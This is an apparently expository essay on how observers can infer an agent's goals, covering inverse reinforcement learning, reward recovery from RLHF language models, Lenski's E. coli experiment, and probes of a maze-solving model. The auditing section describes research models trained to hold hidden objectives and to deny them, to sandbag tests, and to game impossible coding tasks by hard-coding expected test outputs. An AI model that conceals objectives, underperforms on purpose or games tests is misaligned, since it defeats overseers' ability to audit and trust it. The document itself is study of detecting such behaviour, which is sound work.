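Some reward functions that pass look nothing like each other. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which behaviour is best. It is the same kind of "shaping" that engineers use to speed up learning. Here is the result in the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and Φ(A) = 0:

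| Step | Original reward | With Φ(B) = 2 | With Φ(B) = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 2.8 | −3.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original reward, the expected total from either state is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if the agent goes to B and stays, and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it spends one step in A first. With Φ(B) = 2, the expected total from B is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 if the agent stays and −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 if it leaves for one step. From A, the expected total is 2.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 10 if the agent goes to B at once and 9 if it waits one step. The totals from B are each 2 lower than before, but going to B is still better by exactly 1 in both states.

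The rewards in the last column lead to the same best behaviour, even though they look as if they would strongly discourage arriving in B and strongly encourage leaving it. Staying in B is worth 15, while leaving for a step is worth 14.

The reason is that the additions cancel. The number added at the end of one step is taken away at the start of the next, and over a whole life only the number for the starting state remains:

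Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀)

An agent can't change where it started, so a term that depends only on the starting state can't affect its choices. The study notes *Inverse RL* prove the same thing from the equation for action values, where the value of every action in state s shifts by Φ(s). Adding a constant to every reward, as in the box simulation, is the special case in which Φ is the same for every state.

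Shaping matters less than one might expect, because the cancellation doesn't depend on how the environment works. All three columns give the same best behaviour even if someone rearranges the doors between A and B, as long as γ stays at 0.9. They mislead only an observer who takes the numbers to describe what the agent enjoys. A much more serious problem is that behaviour gives no information about options the agent never had. If the agent could never reach a third state C, its behaviour is consistent with any reward for C. Similarly, an engineer who watches her key-collecting program only in levels with yellow keys can't infer whether its goal includes blue ones.

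### Narrowing down the rewards

Watching the same agent at a second discount rate can rule out some shaped rewards. Suppose γ is 0.5 instead of 0.9. With the original reward, staying in B is still the agent's best choice. With the rewards in the last column, staying in B is now worth 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, while leaving gives an immediate reward of 5, so an agent in B should go to A and stay there. An observer who saw the agent stay in B at both rates could therefore rule out the rewards in that column.

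Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general result of this kind for agents whose choices are partly random. These agents get a bonus for keeping their options open, so they choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. This helps the observer, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. In a single environment, the rewards that fit are:

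r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ sets how random the agent's choices are, and E is an average over the states the action might lead to. V can be any function of the state, so one number per state remains unknown however long the observer watches. But Cao and colleagues showed that she can recover the reward up to a single constant if she sees the agent act on the same reward at two different discount rates, or in environments that differ enough.

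One way to change an agent's discount rate might be to end each run at a random step. An agent with γ = 0.9 that has a 4/9 chance of being stopped after every step should behave as if γ were 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. But this works only if the agent knows about the risk and takes it into account.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh went further in 2016 and let the observer design the environments. They showed that an observer who can choose where every action leads needs surprisingly few experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. A simple case shows why. The scale is arbitrary, so the observer can score state A as 0 and state B as 1, and the agent might value state C somewhere in between. The observer offers the agent a choice between C for certain and a machine that sends it to B with probability 0.5 and otherwise to A. If the agent picks the machine, C is worth less than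 0.5, and the next machine should send it to B with probability 0.25. Each choice halves the range of possible values for C, so seven choices narrow it to 1/128.

This is a much better experiment than watching the agent's ordinary behaviour, but it relies on strong assumptions about the agent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that Amin and Singh's result requires the agent to see the whole situation, maximise its reward perfectly, and do so equally well in environments it has never encountered. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, an agent that has never seen such a machine might ignore it, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the agent preferred C.

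Joar Skalse and colleagues asked in 2023 what remains uncertain about a system's reward given unlimited data of various kinds. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves the most uncertainty. Behaviour that is random in a known way leaves only shaping and the moving of reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. The second can do real harm when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to ice half the time and to grass half the time. A reward of 4 for ice and 0 for grass has the same average as 0 for ice and 4 for grass, so no amount of behaviour would distinguish them. But if a thaw makes ice appear only one time in ten, the action is worth 0.4 under the first reward and 3.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues showed that, wherever the consequences of an action have changed, rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can disagree by any amount.

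Whether a reward function is good enough depends on its use. An observer can use any candidate that fits the agent's behaviour to predict what it will do in the same environment, but to predict what it will do in a new one, she needs to have watched it in environments that differ in the relevant way. Moving the coin in CoinRun was so informative because it gave the agent a choice it never had in training.

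### Goals and mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. If she doesn't, new environments may not help her identify the reward. The agent that goes to B might like B and be choosing the best action available, dislike B and be choosing the worst, or care about nothing and be following a fixed habit. In every possible environment, an agent that perfectly minimises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly maximises the negative of that reward.

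Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 paper "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that an agent's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from it.

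One would naturally reply that an agent that minimises a reward it hates is a silly hypothesis, and that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Any pair of p and R that explains the behaviour is enough to compute the behaviour, by running p on R. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself:

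K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

K is the length of the shortest program, and c is the length of a short fixed piece of code. But adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour π can turn it into a bad explanation. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. This explanation has a length of at most K(π) + c′, where c′ is the length of another short piece of code, so it is within a few lines of the simplest possible explanation. The explanation that the agent cares about nothing is about as short.

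Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct account of a person is probably longer than these, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and this can't be inferred from her actions. If so, anyone who chose the shortest explanation would choose a wrong one. Their claim about the correct account's length is less certain than the theorem, since nobody has written such an account and measured it. The size of the fixed pieces of code also depends on the programming language, so the theorem can't rule out that a sensible explanation is slightly shorter in some language.

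For some purposes any of these explanations will do, because they all predict the same actions. The distinction matters a lot to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, or to know what it would do if it became more capable. With better planning, an agent that wants to be in B would get past new obstacles, while one that only goes there out of habit might do nothing new.

People who infer goals therefore always add assumptions about how the agent chooses. The simplest one is that it makes no mistakes. A popular weaker assumption is that it makes random mistakes, and makes costly ones less often:

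Pr(a) ∝ exp( value of a / λ )

With λ = 1, the agent chooses an action worth 1 more than its only alternative about 73% of the time. This model handles careless mistakes well but not consistent ones, because a consistent mistake looks just like a preference.

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or her workplace to the south-east. She walks east, which keeps her equally far from both, so an observer who assumes only that she takes a shortest route can't tell where she is going. But she usually goes north first when she is going to the grocery, so she is probably going to work. For each possible goal, Elhadad and colleagues train a model to imitate examples of the agent pursuing that goal, then check which model best matches a new path. In a small grid world where agents had consistent habits of this kind,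 the method recognised their goals almost perfectly, while a method that assumed optimal behaviour did badly.

This works because somebody already knew which goal the agent was pursuing in each example, and had a list of all the goals it might have. It also leaves open whether the person walks through the park because of a bias or because she enjoys it. Elhadad and colleagues describe it both ways, and they don't have to choose because they only want to predict her destination.

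The same difficulty arises with a trained system. Arghal and colleagues put a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in mazes drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. In one set of 100 runs, the model collected the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time.

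Suppose a model solving mazes often moves towards a key it doesn't need. An observer who assumes that the model makes no mistakes has to conclude that it values keys a little. If she assumes instead that its mistakes are random, she will have trouble explaining why so many lead towards the key. Or perhaps the model has read many descriptions of games in which keys matter, and is confused. To test whether it values keys or is confused, she could put the key at different distances in easy and hard mazes. If the model values keys, it should be willing to take a certain number of extra steps for one, and this number should be similar in easy and hard mazes. If it is confused, it should pick up more useless keys in the mazes where it also makes more of its other mistakes. This test still relies on an assumption about what confusion looks like, but she could check that in mazes without keys.

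A system's capability needs to be checked separately from its goal. The same model chose fewer correct moves as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a consistent failure to reach the goal might show only that the task is too hard.

### Recovering the rewards of language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, a second program called a reward model, which has usually learned from people's comparisons of answers, scores what the language model writes. The training procedure adjusts the language model to raise the scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. If it finds the best compromise, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability:

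π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

π₀ is the original model, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives:

R(x, y) = β ln( π_E(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Suppose the trained model gives one answer four times as often as the original did, and another half as often. The difference in their rewards is then β(ln 4 − ln 0.5), or about 2.1β. But Z(x), the language-model version of the constant that can't be recovered, is the same for every answer to a prompt, so we can't tell from the behaviour whether training scored the answers to this prompt higher than the answers to a different one.

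In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a method on this relation. They trained a network to score an answer from the trained model above several from the original model, and used this score as the recovered reward. To test the method, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The recovered and true rewards ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89, and gave the higher score to the same answer in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs.

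Earlier studies worked mostly with toxicity. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million adjustable numbers, to write less toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic text above the original model's toxic text by a clear margin. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used larger models and calculated a range of plausible rewards instead of one. They also tried the method on models trained to be helpful. The headline figures measure different things, although guessing would score 50% on each:

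| Study | What the recovered reward had to do | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Classify sentences that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic | 84.15% and 88.52% |
| Bou and colleagues, toxicity | Pick out the trained model's text from a pair | 75.2% and 77.3% |
| Bou and colleagues, helpfulness | Pick out the trained model's text from a pair | 72.5% and 72.9% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Choose the answer that the true reward prefers | 83.8% to 87.8% |

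Only the last row directly measures agreement with the reward used in training. In the two middle rows, even the true reward would probably score below 100%, because a trained model sometimes writes something worse than the original model would have.

The figures from Joselowitz and colleagues are the hardest to interpret. Both recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the reward used in training. That is a good result for a toxicity detector, but it shows that neither was a copy of the training reward. The researchers had decided beforehand to look for a difference in toxicity. Training had reduced the larger model's rate of toxic continuations only from 23.65% to about 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from that model was the more accurate of the two. Its accuracy must therefore have come largely from the toxic and non-toxic examples and the model's general knowledge of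 language, and much less from how training had changed the model's behaviour.

The results from Joselowitz and colleagues also illustrate that different rewards can fit the same behaviour. They saved the recovered reward at 60 points during the calculation. Eight of these versions classified sentences about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic text and others gave large rewards for harmless text. They see this as an advantage, since a designer can choose whichever version suits her purpose. But someone who wants to know which reward the model was trained on still can't tell.

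### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the number of rewards that fit by paying special attention to difficult pairs, in which a candidate reward prefers the wrong text or barely prefers the right one. They measured how far the recovered reward was from the true one after removing differences of scale and of a constant. On this measure 0 means identical and 2 means exactly opposite. These are the results for one family of methods:

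| Method | Classification score (F1) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs treated alike | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Difficult cases found using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Difficult cases found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' own figures, the best classifier was the furthest from the true reward, although they write that it came closest. They also prove that giving difficult pairs extra weight leaves fewer candidate rewards, but this helps only if the true reward is still among them. Their method pushes the trained model's text to score clearly higher in each difficult pair, and in some of those pairs the original model's text may have been less toxic.

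Bou and colleagues met a similar problem. They divided their data into five rounds and started each round with the range of rewards left by the previous one. This narrowed the range much more in total than a single round did, though pairwise accuracy fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.2%. The total is a little misleading because it adds up the narrowing over every number in the reward function. If they used all 2,048 numbers with which this model represents text, the typical uncertainty about each one fell by only about 16%. The calculation also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. If it isn't, more data will make the observer more confident without leading her to the true reward.

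A more revealing check is to train the original model again with the recovered reward. When Bou and colleagues did this with the reward from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but meaningless. That reward had compared ordinary sentences reasonably well, but the examples must have contained few such fragments, so nothing had stopped it from scoring them highly. With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as with the true reward.

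Beigi and colleagues ran the same check. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the retrained models' answers to those of the originally trained models in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, so the two were nearly indistinguishable. This shows that the recovered reward is a good substitute for the true one in that kind of training, but not that the rewards are identical. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards could produce the same model, and say that instead of the exact training reward they need only one that explains how the model's behaviour changed.

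Beigi and colleagues broke the reward they had inferred into components and found some that favoured padding and others that favoured refusing harmless requests. Penalising the second kind in further training reduced such refusals from 23.4% to 8.2%. To find these components, they needed a small set of answers already marked as exploiting the training reward. The method is therefore better at tracing a fault that an engineer suspects than at finding one that nobody has thought of.

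### The training reward or the model's own goal

All these researchers judged their methods by comparing the recovered reward with the training reward or with the property the training reward was meant to measure. This is a sensible check, since the training reward is the one answer they know, but the system may have learned a different goal. For example, a method that returned "10 points for the coin" for the CoinRun agent would correctly identify the training reward but not what the agent pursued.

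The formula for language models does not show when this happens, because it converts any change in behaviour into a reward, whatever caused the change. If an engineer accidentally damaged a model so that it repeated every sentence, the formula would yield a reward for repetition. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's bad explanation, in which an agent is rewarded for whatever it does. A reward calculated this way summarises how two models differ, and calling it a goal is justified only if it predicts what the trained model will do in situations that were not used to calculate it.

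Comparing two models also hides whatever they have in common. If the original model already tended to flatter people and training didn't change this, flattery would contribute nothing to the recovered reward. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a reward recovered from detoxification data may miss the model's broader preferences. Like Bou and colleagues, they treat each piece of text as a single choice. That is reasonable for a twenty-word continuation, but it can't represent a goal that a model pursues over many steps, such as keeping control of a computer.

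To test whether these methods can recover a learned goal, researchers would need a model that has probably learned the wrong one. They could reward politeness in training, but arrange the prompts so that the polite answers were always the short ones. They would then infer a reward from the model's answers to one set of prompts, and use it to predict whether the model will give a long polite answer or a short rude one on another set. They should check that prediction against what the model does, even where its behaviour conflicts with the training reward. If the first set of prompts also never separated politeness from length, the method should report that either goal is possible. Bou and colleagues infer a range of plausible rewards, which is more useful here than a single one. When they inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts, the spread of those rewards identified the affected texts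 far better than a toxicity classifier did.

Behaviour is also weaker evidence if a system can recognise when it is being tested. Partly for this reason, Arghal and colleagues examined their model's internal activity as well as its moves.

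## What training records and internal evidence add

A developer has more evidence than the system's behaviour. She can read the reward code, search the training data, load copies of the system saved during training, and retrain it with one thing changed. She can also record the network's internal activity as it runs. Someone who wants to know why people like sugar can scan living brains, but has nothing like the training records.

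### What each record can settle

Suppose an engineer's key-collecting program picks up a yellow coin. She can read the reward code and see that training never gave points for coins. But the code doesn't show whether the program pursues yellow things or misidentified the coin as a key.

She can use the training data to check which goals the points could have distinguished. If none of her 100,000 levels contains a blue key or a yellow coin, the points couldn't have distinguished a preference for keys from a preference for yellow things. If 5,000 levels contain one, a preference for yellow would have lost the program points. That makes the preference less likely, although the agents that kept collecting shields instead of apples suggest that training may not remove a preference that loses only a few points. She will also find only the features she thinks to search for.

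Copies of the program saved during training show when a preference appeared. If a copy from halfway through training goes for yellow coins and an earlier copy doesn't, something between the two caused the change. But the program played thousands of levels in that time, and any of them could be responsible.

Retraining is the most informative because it is an intervention. The engineer can start again from the earlier copy, leave out the levels she suspects, and see whether the preference still appears. Langosco and colleagues used retraining this way when they moved the coin in 2% of their levels. She should also repeat the original training several times with different random choices, because otherwise she can't tell the effect of the missing levels from luck. Even then, she learns only what this kind of training usually produces, and her original program might be an exception. Developers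 of large language models can rarely afford to repeat all of the training, so they would probably have to retrain a smaller model, or repeat only the last stage, and hope that the result carries over.

An examiner outside the company may have none of these records. If the company publishes the network's adjustable numbers but not its training data, she can study the finished system in as much detail as she likes, but she has to reason backwards from it to explain how it came to have its goals, as a biologist does with a living animal.

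### Bacteria with a record

Some biologists do have a record of the evolution they study. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That growth takes about 6.64 doublings (log₂ 100), so the bacteria go through more than six generations a day. The researchers freeze a sample of every population every 500 generations (Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). These samples serve as a fossil record that can be revived by thawing.

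Researchers can grow bacteria in competition with their own ancestors. Half of the populations carry a harmless mutation that gives their colonies a different colour on a test plate, so a researcher can mix two strains in one flask and count each of them later. If the strains differ in only one other mutation, and the cells that have it leave more descendants, that mutation caused their greater success. The experiment therefore tests almost exactly what Sober means by "selection for".

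The liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and this inability is one of the traits microbiologists use to define the species. In January 2003 a researcher noticed that one flask had become much cloudier than the others. Such cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the team threw the population away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. About three weeks later the flask went cloudy again. The cells in it were living on citrate, and they had mutations that distinguished this population from the other eleven, so they weren't contaminants. The researchers tested older samples and found that weak citrate users had first appeared shortly before generation 31,500.

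Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for the long wait for citrate use. One was that it needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, in which case bacteria from every stage should be equally unlikely to evolve it again. The other was that it depended on earlier mutations that had built up in this population, in which case bacteria from later stages should evolve it again more often.

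Blount therefore replayed the population's evolution from different points in its history. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Citrate use evolved again 19 times, but only in clones from after generation 20,000, and even in these only about once in a trillion cell divisions.

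If the early cells had mutated at that rate too, the 17.4 trillion cells tested should have produced about 17 citrate users, and the probability of finding none would have been e^(−17.4), or about one in 36 million. The rate is only approximate, but even if it were a fifth as high, the probability would be about 3%. So this population's history very probably mattered.

The replays didn't show which earlier mutations mattered or why they had spread. Blount and his colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 clones and found that citrate use began with a copying error that duplicated a stretch of DNA. The duplication put a copy of a citrate transporter gene, normally silent when oxygen is present, under the control of a switch that works with oxygen. Erik Quandt and colleagues later identified one of the earlier mutations that mattered, in a gene called gltA. The duplication did serious damage to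 cells without this mutation but was harmless or slightly useful to cells that had it.

The gltA mutation also helps cells grow on acetate, and Quandt and colleagues suggested that it originally spread for that reason. It appeared before any cell could eat citrate, but a biologist who had only the finished citrate-eating bacteria could easily have concluded that it was selected because it helped them eat citrate. Once the bacteria had become good at using citrate, the mutation became harmful, and later mutations in the same gene reversed its effect.

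### What the frozen samples leave open

Another group of biologists kept *E. coli* under continuous selection for much longer than a day at a time and obtained 46 citrate-using mutants in 12 to 100 generations. They concluded that citrate use was rare in Lenski's flasks because of his experimental conditions. Two of the group, Minnich and Hovde, return to this work in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), a letter on how to interpret his result. Lenski has replied that his own team also produced citrate users within weeks in replays that started from the later clones.

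These findings are compatible because the replays showed that earlier mutations made a difference under Lenski's conditions, and history may well matter less under others. Likewise, an engineer who finds that a program's early training determined its later goal has shown this for only one way of training it. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) still called it unclear why citrate use had taken so long to evolve and had evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

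The frozen samples also don't record what happened to the flasks. After citrate use evolved, bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) tested whether the citrate users had finally outcompeted them. They restarted the population twenty times from the sample frozen 500 generations before the extinction, and the bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived the next 500 generations every time. The researchers concluded that some rare disturbance had killed them off, but even with living samples from before and after the extinction, they could only guess what it was.

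Nobody could do experiments like these on human psychology. Fifty thousand human generations, at 25 years each, would take 1.25 million years, and nobody has living samples of the ancestors who liked sugar less. People also aren't clones, so any two people differ in far more than how much they like sugar. Even with a frozen Stone Age embryo and no ethical objections, a researcher would have to raise the child in the modern world.

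A developer with saved copies is in a much better position. She could take copies from ten stages of training, give them all the same final stage, and see which ones pursued yellow things. If only the later copies did, she would know that something earlier in training had made this more likely, and could look for it in the data. She might also find, as Quandt and colleagues did, that it had originally been useful for something else.

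### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can test how well an examiner identifies a model's objective without such records by training a model to have an objective and hiding the training from her. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a language model that they trained to exploit flaws in how training scored it, and then trained further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective.

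That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model. A team can also play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In a similar game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the models deliberately did badly on tests, and their behaviour alone wasn't enough to identify them.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Some versions learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then used one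 of two methods to train each version not to admit to the behaviour. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, way of instilling it and way of hiding it.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. It examined every model 16 times with each tool:

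| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper program writing many openings | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixed openings for the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
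| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tool worked mainly on models that had learned from documents. On these it succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model to hide its behaviour. This is probably because such a model, given the opening of a document, continues with text similar to the documents it learned from. The investigator then recovers part of the training record that the researchers had withheld.

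Something similar happened with the models that were positive only towards Anthropic's researchers. The investigator rarely discovered this behavior by chatting with them. When it made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, so it checked how the models treated people from different companies. It then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs with one of the four versions and 14 of 16 with another.

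The models trained on conversations and penalised for admissions were the hardest to examine. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. An investigator who doesn't know how a model was trained therefore can't judge how much weight to give to finding nothing.

Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped the investigator a little at best. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. They did sometimes give it a useful lead. One model was sceptical about laws regulating AI, and the investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With a tool that breaks internal activity into features people can name,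 it noticed features related to regulation and succeeded in 8 runs. But two of the tools that needed no internal access led to success in 15 runs each.

The investigator sometimes had a relevant clue and still failed to identify the behavior. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. The internal features were related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The transcripts described this directly, but the investigator took it for flattery. An assistant that gushes at its user could fit either description, so the investigator needed a further test, such as whether the enthusiasm grew even when there was nothing to praise.

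These success rates may be a poor guide to finding a goal that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces inside a model, which may make it easier to examine. A developer could also have solved many of their cases by reading a few training documents, since these described the behaviour. No such document exists when a program trained on yellow keys comes to pursue yellow things. On the other hand, a more capable investigator would probably make better use of the same tools.

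Most of the 14 behaviours are also habits more than goals. A model that gets peppier with each message isn't necessarily trying to achieve anything. One of the behaviours, secretly wanting users to become attached, describes an outcome. But an investigator who noticed that model steering conversations towards feelings would still have to check whether it tried another approach when the first failed.

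### Reading a map inside the network

Arghal and colleagues examined the internal activity of their maze-solving language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to see whether it encoded the locations of the agent and the goal. They trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's activity and a square's coordinates whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. By running the probe on every square, they could reconstruct the map encoded in the activity.

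The probe's map was right about roughly 70% of squares and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was within two steps of the true position on average, even in the largest mazes. A simpler probe, which could only take a weighted sum of the activity, scored 39.1% on mazes where the full probe scored 75.7%, so the information was present but not in a simple form.

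Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given the map decoded from it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. This suggests that the model often moved sensibly toward a goal whose position it represented slightly wrong. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model wasn't pursuing the goal very hard.

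However, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than they fitted the decoded map. Across maze sizes, about 87% of moves were right in the real maze and 82.5% in the decoded one. If the model steered by exactly the decoded map, its moves should have fitted that map better. The researchers think the mismatch arose because they had to choose a single goal square when the activity was spread over several. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

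They also tried to decode the model's plans. Before the model had written out its reasoning, a probe could predict its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses among four directions. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because real routes contain long straight stretches, and a probe that had learned only what routes usually look like would also beat it. The researchers did check that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself. If it had been, larger probes should have done consistently better than smaller ones, but they did not.

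### From a decoded goal to a goal that drives action

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Similarly, a doctor can work out how fast a heart is pumping by listening to it thump, though the noise doesn't move any blood. A probe may be able to read the position of the goal from activity that has no effect on the next move.

Another gap in this case is that "goal" was the name of a square in the maze. The maze was in the model's instructions, so the model's activity was bound to contain some trace of that square's location, just as it contained traces of the walls. Finding that trace shows that the model processed its instructions, but not that reaching the square is its learned goal.

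To find out whether a piece of activity drives action, an experimenter has to change it. Suppose the goal is to the left, and the model moves right only 5% of the time. She runs the model on a second maze with the goal to the right, copies part of its internal activity, and inserts this into a run on the first maze. The effect is:

effect = Pr(right | first maze, copied activity inserted) − Pr(right | first maze)

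If the model now moves right 90% of the time, the effect is 0.85, and this activity helps determine where the model goes. If it still moves right 5% of the time, the effect is zero. The model may not use the activity, or the same information may exist elsewhere in the network, as when two genes can each perform the other's function.

Arghal and colleagues tried this. A network of this kind processes text in a series of layers. When they changed one layer at the places where they had used probes to read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the model's answer.

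Those two successes are weak evidence about a goal. The model has access to the maze only through its activity at that text, so replacing all of that activity amounts to giving the model a different maze. Likewise, the activity just before the answer produces the answer, so replacing all of it is close to replacing the move. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between the map and the moves.

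A network's internal representations can affect its outputs. Arghal and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that its representation of the board affected its predictions.

Even a successful intervention on the map would show only that the model uses it to reach the square specified in its instructions. A learned goal should also affect the model's behavior when the instructions don't call for it. The useless key is a better case, because the model sometimes took detours to collect it. If an experimenter could remove the key from the model's internal map while leaving it in the maze, and the detours stopped, she would know that they depended on representing a key. To test whether the model pursued the key for its own sake or as a way to open a door, she could then make the model represent every route as already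 open and see whether it still went for the key.

Interventions can also mislead. In the audits, Sheshadri and colleagues added a pattern to the models' activity that was meant to make them more honest. The altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following this up. A confession produced this way doesn't necessarily show that the model already had the behaviour it admitted to.

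### A model's own account of its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text seems like evidence of their goals. In the mazes, the reasoning was closely connected with the next move. Once GPT-OSS-20B had finished reasoning, it gave one move a probability close to 1, although its moves could differ between runs on the same maze. After reasoning, probes predicted 66.5% of next moves correctly, up from 41.5%, but the accuracy of the map they decoded fell from about 75% to 60%.

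So the reasoning probably helps determine the move. But the model can correctly write what it will do and still leave out what made it prefer that move. Suppose it writes that it will fetch the key because the key may open a door. An experimenter can test this explanation by deleting that sentence and letting the model continue. If it still fetches the key, the sentence probably wasn't the reason. She could also add a statement that the maze has no doors, which should end the detours if the explanation is right. Editing the text is much easier than altering internal activity because she can read what she is changing.

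Training can also change what a model writes about itself without changing what it does. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to admit to their hidden behaviours. The models often confessed readily before this training and far less afterwards, but every one still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. Penalising confessions worked better than only giving the models examples of discreet answers.

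A model's denial that it has a hidden objective can be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how often a model with such an objective would also deny it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model with a hidden objective denies having one 20% of the time, and a model without one denies it 95% of the time. A denial then favours the conclusion that the model has no hidden objective by a factor of 0.95 / 0.2, or almost 5. If training against admissions raises that 20% to 90%, the factor falls to about 1.06.

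A developer can look up whether training ever penalised a model for what it admitted or for what it wrote in its reasoning, and may then know roughly how far to trust the model's denials. An outside examiner who reads the same words can't tell whether training included such penalties.

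## Does human evolution show what trained systems will pursue?

Nobody can record the internal activity of a system that doesn't exist yet. People who want to predict what future AI systems will pursue have therefore often argued from the process that produced human intelligence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection resembles training, with fitness as the training objective.
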